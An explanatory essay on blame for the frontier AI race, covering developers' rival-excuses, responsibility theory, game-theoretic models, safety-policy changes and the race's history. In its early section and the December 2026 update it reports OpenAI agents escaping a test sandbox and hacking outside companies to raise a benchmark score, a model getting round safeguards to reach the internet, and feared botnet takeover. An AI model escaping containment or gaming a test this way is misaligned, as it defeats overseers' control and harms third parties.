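# Who is to blame for the AI race when every developer blames its rivals?

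## What is the AI race, and why is blame for it hard to place?

The AI race is a competition in which companies build and release more capable artificial intelligence faster than they would if their rivals weren't doing the same. The leading companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Chinese developers are some months behind and mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

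Leaders at several of these companies now think the pace is dangerous. They also say that competitors, or China, leave them little choice. If each is right about the others, it seems that nobody is to blame for the race.

### What the developers compete for

The companies tend to avoid the word "race" in public, but Siegler (2026) uses it in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* and lists several goals that the developers are racing toward. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Another is recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The developers also compete for researchers, for the best current model, and sometimes just for the top score on a test.

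AI developers are also competing for market share and investors' money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was winning this contest while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reports that in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week when the companies' leaders spoke of slowing down. A chief executive who wants to slow down therefore has to consider shareholders as well as rivals, which complicates the claim that rivals alone set the pace.

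### Why their own leaders are worried

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued for years that a careful company could succeed commercially and lead others to adopt better habits. By September 2026 he thought this was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take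 over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* presented his remarks alongside those of two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he believed the company was trying its best.

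Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and others in the field would put it far lower or higher. But it matters for blame that senior people at the developers hold such views and publish them. A company whose leaders have issued these warnings cannot easily plead ignorance, so its remaining excuse is pressure from rivals.

### The puzzle of mutual excuse

With two developers, A and B, the puzzle runs in four steps.

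1. A says that it moves faster than it thinks safe because B forces its pace.
2. B says the same of A.
3. Each says that it would slow down if the other did.
4. So each has an excuse, and the race has no author.

The public record fits this pattern fairly well. Martin thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is willing to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage, and that the same holds for Google and xAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to back an international means of slowing development. Governments reason the same way about each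 other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" when he rejected the idea.

The claim that a developer is not to blame for its pace because competitors force it can be called the rival defence. When every developer uses it, each is both under pressure and a source of pressure on others, so an accurate account of its own predicament must include what it does to its rivals. If A's excuse is true, B's speed wrongs A, or at least harms it. But B's excuse is equally true, so A is doing the same to B.

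Two of the four steps look shakier than the others. Step three is a claim that a company can easily make about what it would do in circumstances it has seldom faced. Step four infers that "there is no author" from "no single company is the author". When two people goad each other into a fight, neither is its sole author, but most onlookers would still say that the fight had two authors. Whether that verdict also applies to companies under real competitive pressure depends on what kind of responsibility is in question.

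### Responsibility for the past and for the future

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame for something already done or brought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that it usually has two parts, which are that the agent caused the harm and that the agent deserves blame for causing it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, for example, causes a crash but may not deserve blame. Similarly, a developer that uses the rival defence can admit that it is speeding up AI but deny that it is at fault.

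Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done or prevented. It doesn't require an account of who caused the problem. The duty may come from a community or from morality itself, and it leaves the agent some room to judge how to bring about a better state of affairs. Causing a problem may be one reason an agent has to fix it, but ability also matters. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that the party who did the harm is sometimes not the one now able to repair it.

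Suppose that competition really did leave Anthropic or OpenAI no safe way to slow down alone in 2026. The rival defence could then fully excuse them for racing, but each might still have a duty to work towards conditions in which slowing down was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes blame those who fail to take such duties seriously, so a developer that neglects this duty now may later be blamed for that neglect.

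### One agent or several

Calling a group responsible is also ambiguous, as Chant (2014) shows with a gang of bank robbers. It may mean only that each robber is responsible for his own contribution to the heist, which hardly anyone disputes. It may also mean that the gang itself bears some responsibility beyond that of its members, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

The stronger reading has good support in the case of companies. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organised body can be a group agent, with its own goals and decisions. In his view, such an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over what it chooses. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people.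 An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual was found legally liable to a degree that matched the disaster. If the company itself is an agent, the remaining blame can fall on it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers have boards, policies and chains of command, and they pass List's test about as well as any corporation does. The rival defence casts doubt on the third condition, control.

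The frontier developers as a group have no common board and no procedure for making collective decisions. The philosopher Peter French calls such a loose collection an aggregate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility for what an aggregate does falls on its members separately. This is shared responsibility, in which several parties each bear part of the responsibility for one outcome without forming a single agent. Blaming "the industry" is therefore only a first step, because the industry is not an agent. The blame has to be divided among particular companies, and perhaps governments and investors as well.

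Still, an aggregate can become an organized group. Larry May, who has written on shared responsibility, uses the term "putative group" for a loose collection of people with enough leadership and solidarity to set up proper decision procedures if they chose to. The AI companies seem closer to that than to a crowd in the street, because there are only a handful of them and their chief executives know one another and answered Amodei's September essay within a day.

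### Two games

Economists and political scientists would call the race a collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two simple two-player models describe much of the problem. They are easy to confuse, but they have different implications for blame.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing captures the market if the rival slows down and avoids defeat if the rival races. Both therefore race, though both would prefer the outcome in which both slow down. Neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down, since each gains by breaking it. Cooperation normally requires repeated dealings or an outsider who can punish a breach.

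In an assurance game, each developer's best outcome is that both slow down, and its worst is slowing down alone. Each therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so mutual racing and mutual slowing are both stable once established. The developers lack confidence in each other, and good evidence about the other side's conduct could be enough to move them from racing to slowing.

Commentators mostly use the first model, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* does, and so does *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND. But the model doesn't fit well with the third step of the puzzle, where developers say "We would slow if they would". In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer would pull ahead if its rival slowed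 down, whereas in an assurance game it would slow down too.

Martin too writes that the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he then describes them as wanting an assurance. Both descriptions could fit if each developer sees itself as a willing cooperator and suspects its rival of being an opportunist. If both are wrong about the other, the race is partly the result of a mistake. The excuse is then weaker than it looks, because a company that could easily find out whether its rival would reciprocate, and does not try, is no longer simply a victim of the situation. If one of them is right about its rival, the rival's claim that it would slow down is false.

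### Three things to blame someone for

"Who is to blame for the race?" combines three questions, and the same company may look good on one and bad on another.

A developer might be to blame for starting the race. That depends on decisions made some years ago, so a company that entered late is innocent of this charge, however fast it now develops AI. The defence that rivals are racing too is weakest here, at least for the developer that moved first, because its rivals were not yet racing.

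A developer might be to blame for keeping the race going. The defence that rivals left it no choice fits this charge, but it is complicated by an admission from one developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, but grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Anthropic induces others to race there too. Amodei replies that the company's influence has on balance lowered the risk. That may be so, but it is a defence of the results, which is separate from the claim that the company had no choice.

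Or a developer might be to blame for not trying to end the race. The philosopher Virginia Held imagined three passers-by who find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held thinks they are responsible, as a group, for failing to organise themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia finds this puzzling and would put the blame on the three individually. Under both views, the three cannot all escape blame by pointing at one another. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because the passers-by did not cause the collapse and had nothing to lose by helping.

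### Where matters stand in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the argument, have each independently delayed training for a limited time. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building it, until January at the earliest. Both companies admit that they lose ground through such delays, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is plausible because Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually only months apart, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

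Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it is voluntary and not legally binding. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since published an essay that calls for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but also credits competition with driving progress. Amodei wants legislation to govern the pace of AI development and still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

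## What have the developers said about who forces their pace?

Some AI executives attribute their pace to rival companies, some to China, and some to the money at stake. Others argue that someone will build the technology anyway, or that the world is safer if a careful company is among those building it. Only some of these explanations are versions of the rival defence, in which an executive claims that competitors left the company no choice. Executives who say "better us than them" are claiming that they made a good choice.

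Public statements are good evidence of what a company claimed and when, but much weaker evidence of why it acted, because investors, regulators, recruits and staff all hear them. Karpf points out that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion "total addressable market" (the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer) while preparing to sell shares. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, complained that tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort, reported by Axios, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

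Developers may also understate their fears in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. Statements that carry some risk for the speaker, such as an admission of fault or a promise that outsiders can check, deserve more weight than either kind of spin.

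### Rival companies

In February 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed to rivals to explain why the company had just dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. He told TIME that it hadn't made sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. He didn't name the competitors in that remark.

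Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, both suggesting that no single AI company could slow down without input from regulators. That spreads the blame more widely than Kaplan did, to governments as well as competitors.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, told a company-wide meeting in September 2026 that the company was open to slowing down, "potentially alongside other labs", according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. On 12 September he replied to Amodei's essay in a post on X, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (the post is quoted in full in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject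 for weeks and would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

None of this blames a rival. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Associated Press in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). To the extent that a company can act without waiting, it isn't being forced. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd for anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

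Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's essay, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). His reply didn't commit xAI to anything. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance, citing as evidence that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing share sales. The newspaper has its own interest in that interpretation, but its observation about the companies' conduct is fair.

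The developers mostly blame competition in general. The person who named specific companies was Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He was accusing both companies of racing, not using their rivalry to excuse either one.

### China

Amodei makes the case about China more forcefully than any other head of an American developer. In his September essay, he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has also made clear that it would strongly oppose any policy it thought would help China overtake the United States, according to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), an account of Guardian reporting by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

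In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted to deny those countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give the democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. On this argument, China limits how far the Americans can slow down, depending on the size of their lead, but doesn't require them to go as fast as they can. By September Amodei thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, China doesn't explain the present pace, which leaves competition among American companies and the money they hope to make.

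Other executives say much less about China. According to the same account in 观察者网, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg treat the contest mainly as a business and economic matter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seldom speaks about China in public, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, supports the use of Chinese models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disagrees with Amodei's focus on China but is also pessimistic about cooperation between the US and China. So it is misleading to suggest that the developers all blame China equally.

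### The government's version

American officials have made the strongest version of the argument about China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC in May 2026 that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails only because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 8 September he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

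A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for the remark. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same week, arguing that whoever wins the AI race wins.

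Bessent's reasoning rules out Amodei's middle course, because if nothing else matters once China is ahead, no safety benefit could justify even a small risk of losing the lead. He was also predicting what Beijing would do, and some evidence supports him. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down. In December, Chinese AI experts rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). But rejecting a rival's public appeal is different from refusing a deal that binds both sides, and the experts don't speak for the Chinese government.

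The developers contributed to this. The Guardian reported that Trump was repeating what the AI industry had argued for years. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a report urging Washington to launch an effort like the Manhattan Project and reach superintelligence before China. Within months, a congressional commission on relations with China had adopted similar reasoning in its annual report. A developer that now says it can't slow down because the government won't regulate should be asked what it told the government about China. This question matters more for companies that lobbied on the point than for those, such as Google DeepMind, whose leaders said little.

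### Money, inevitability and "better us than them"

No chief executive of a leading developer has said outright that investors force the company to race. Amodei has come closest. In the January essay he described AI as a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year, so tempting that civilisation struggles to restrain the technology at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called this his bleakest passage. In September he wrote of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". He was describing pressures on the whole industry, and he presented Anthropic as having tried to resist them.

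Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow. On that account, the danger for Meta was commercial defeat. This is a weaker excuse than the others, because a company chooses to seek investors' money and to promise them growth. OpenAI showed that it has some choice when it said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

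Musk has relied more on inevitability. He told an audience of young founders in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. Amodei wrote in January that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". Executives who say that AI is coming anyway are claiming that staying out would change almost nothing. That differs from saying that rivals force the pace, which implies that staying out or slowing down would do too much harm. Both claims could be true, but they need different evidence. The word "nearly" also matters, because a delay of even a few months would help people who want more time for safety research.

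Anthropic was also founded on the view that it makes things better by taking part. In November Amodei wrote that a careful company could publish safety techniques for others to adopt and attract talented people who then push its competitors to match it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and he denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Yet his line about authoritarian states in the same essay is about who builds AI first. The two statements are consistent only if he means that America must beat China but Anthropic needn't beat its American rivals. That position does not excuse Anthropic for keeping up with OpenAI.

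### Rivals' conduct in the safety frameworks

The developers have also written the rival defence into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they'll take as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks deserve more attention than interviews because companies draft them carefully and can be held to them later.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rival developers to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune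 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI has since described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The reasoning behind the third condition is that a safeguard prevents less harm once someone else offers the same dangerous capability without it. If a rival released a model that readily helps people make a biological weapon, strict controls on OpenAI's model would stop fewer attacks, because attackers could use the rival's. The reasoning is sound on this point, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. And since its safeguards need only be better than that rival's, the least careful developer could end up setting the minimum standard.

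Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a looser version of OpenAI's clause in February 2025. The company recommended certain safeguards to the industry as a whole, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition could apply if other developers simply failed to act, while OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

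### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic had gone furthest in promising to act alone, so its retreat is the most revealing. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, applied regardless of what other companies did. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

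Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Amodei and the company's board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. The policy attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

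Anthropic then conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face the pressure later. The company was arranging in advance to be free to respond if rivals forced it to, and was not claiming that they already had.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and they differ somewhat from the reasoning in the policy.

1. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
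2. The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly.
3. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Kaplan gave TIME a different reason, that competitors are moving fast, and Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. All of the reasons may have played a part, but outsiders can't tell from them which one was decisive, or whether the board would have kept the promise without one of them.

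The third reason also isn't enough by itself. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place, and a company can pause by itself. Being unable to build the safeguards is a reason to drop that promise only if pausing alone would be useless or harmful because others would carry on. Anthropic's argument therefore relies on the rival defence more than the post suggests. Anthropic also reported that it had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and "at reasonable costs", so competition had not yet made caution too expensive.

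In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument for its own models | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
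| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

No row requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which is also the one its leaders describe when they worry about a race to the bottom. The two promises to delay also depend on standards of "clear" and "strong" evidence, so neither takes effect when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. The company remains free to delay anyway, as it did in November 2026. By July, after four further revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to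 competitors.

The second commitment could, however, raise standards. If every frontier developer could show that its models were safe, Anthropic would have to match the best of them or stop. A purely opportunistic company would have little reason to make this commitment. Anthropic's position resembles that of a player in the assurance game, who will cooperate given good evidence that the others are cooperating.

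### Denials and admissions

When Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a new superintelligence team in November 2025, he wrote that the company rejected narratives about a race to AGI and saw its work as part of a wider effort to improve people's lives. If Microsoft isn't racing, it doesn't need to blame rivals for its pace, but it also can't blame them later without explaining what changed. And forming a team to build superintelligence is hard to distinguish from joining the competition.

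Amodei has admitted more than any other chief executive. In the November essay he conceded that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" in handling the tension between leading the field and speeding it up, though he thought its record supported the strategy overall. Writing in September about the escape of OpenAI's agents, he said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. He did not say that Anthropic was to blame for the race.

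His three-step September plan also left room for Anthropic to act without waiting for competitors. He thought that limits on the pace of progress needed the cooperation of other companies and governments, but that letting outside evaluators work inside the company did not. Anthropic committed itself to that step alone.

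## Who started the race, and who set its pace?

A developer that blames its rivals may have helped to create or provoke them, so it matters who moved first. Companies in a race can play three roles. An initiator starts a new competition, an escalator raises the speed or stakes of an existing one, and a follower speeds up to avoid falling behind. Companies change roles from one episode to the next, and OpenAI has played all three.

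Much of the early evidence comes from emails that surfaced in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Later evidence comes mostly from reporters' interviews with unnamed employees. The emails are a better guide to motives because they were not written for the public.

### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

When Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, few investors were interested in AI. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money* that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Two years later, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned themselves. Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind all took part, but Google won the auction with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent so that its technology didn't turn into something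 dangerous. But with big companies now buying up researchers, he decided he had no choice but to sell.

This was an early form of the rival defence, and it was only partly true, because the founders could still insist on a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. They turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which refused those conditions, and sold to Google for $650 million.

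The sale in January 2014 scared Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival, according to Fortune (2026). Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, raised the idea of a new laboratory in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

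Altman objected to Google winning rather than to its speed, and a second laboratory was never likely to slow it down. Competition over pay began on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its plans, when Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. By February he was writing that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

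The founders thought about safety. Emails that OpenAI published show that Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group". But in January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its work away might increase the risk to the world. The founders shared Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", in the words of an email catalogued by Tech Emails. That fear seems to have outweighed any worry that a contest would speed up AI development.

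### Microsoft's money and Anthropic's split

Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in late 2017, failed, and left early in 2018. OpenAI suddenly needed money, and Microsoft supplied $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft was following Google too. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of rivals' early AI work. He began to take it seriously when he saw that they had built language models Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

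Amodei was then leading OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. He thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers had asked the board to remove Altman, and had left when it refused. They founded Anthropic in early 2021 to build AI under tighter controls.

Anthropic therefore didn't start the race, but its chief executive, Amodei, had helped make it possible. At OpenAI, he had also worked on the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power. That finding gave anyone with enough money a way to compete, as he has acknowledged. His departure also gave OpenAI a rival whose staff knew its methods.

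### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei withheld it for further safety testing because he feared its consequences and wanted to avoid triggering a race. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, but he thought it was "not totally clear-cut". Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 calling the decision "very commercially expensive". He gave these accounts afterwards and they flatter his company, but other reporting supports the claim that Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT.

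OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, its executives told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks instead. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots. They also thought that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT on 30 November, thirteen days after the executives' instruction.

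Roose didn't name the rivals. More than three years later, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) cited four people who said that OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot and that Altman immediately ordered a competing product. The two accounts agree on the timing and don't conflict. If both are right, Anthropic's attempt to avoid a race contributed to one.

The episode shows a weakness in private restraint. In an assurance game, holding back helps only if the other side knows about it and expects it to last. OpenAI apparently knew that the chatbot existed, but neither account suggests that OpenAI knew Anthropic had decided to withhold it. A public announcement might have reassured OpenAI, or it might have led OpenAI to see that it could enter the market first.

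OpenAI moved first here. No competitor had yet succeeded with a comparable public product, and OpenAI's executives feared coming second. Neither Roose nor Reuters identifies a safety test that OpenAI skipped, and the model was old. But OpenAI allowed two weeks for the release, and it gave ChatGPT more freedom on sensitive subjects than its image generator DALL-E 2, whose safeguards Altman and other executives had found heavy-handed.

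### Google's "code red"

Google had judged its own chatbot Meena too risky to release in 2020, and had offered a later one, LaMDA, to only a small number of people. Google was partly being cautious, and it may also have been slow. Mustafa Suleyman, then at Google, has said of LaMDA, "We were desperate to try and ship it", according to ITPro.

ChatGPT changed Google's plans in nine days. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a slate of AI products immediately. He assigned Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, to persuade the company's Advanced Technology Review Council to drop its usual caution. A Google safety manager recalled Walker telling the council's executives, "This is the company priority."

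Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to slides described in a New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve products more quickly. Teams would conduct some reviews of their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Google chose to hurry even though its own analysis at the time found its technology worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual or violent content.

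Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, is the clearest case of a shortened safety process. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, another New York Times reprint, reports that two reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release in March 2023. Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for the reviews, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Gennai said that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

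### Microsoft and the Bing launch

Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August, Altman and Brockman showed GPT-4 to Gates and Nadella, and it answered 59 of 60 advanced biology questions correctly. By October, Microsoft was adding the technology to its search engine, Bing. That month it also moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups.

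Microsoft also tested the new Bing in India, where users encountered its erratic behaviour months before the public launch, Fortune (2023) reported. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed it. OpenAI also warned Microsoft, its partner and investor, to integrate GPT-4 slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes.

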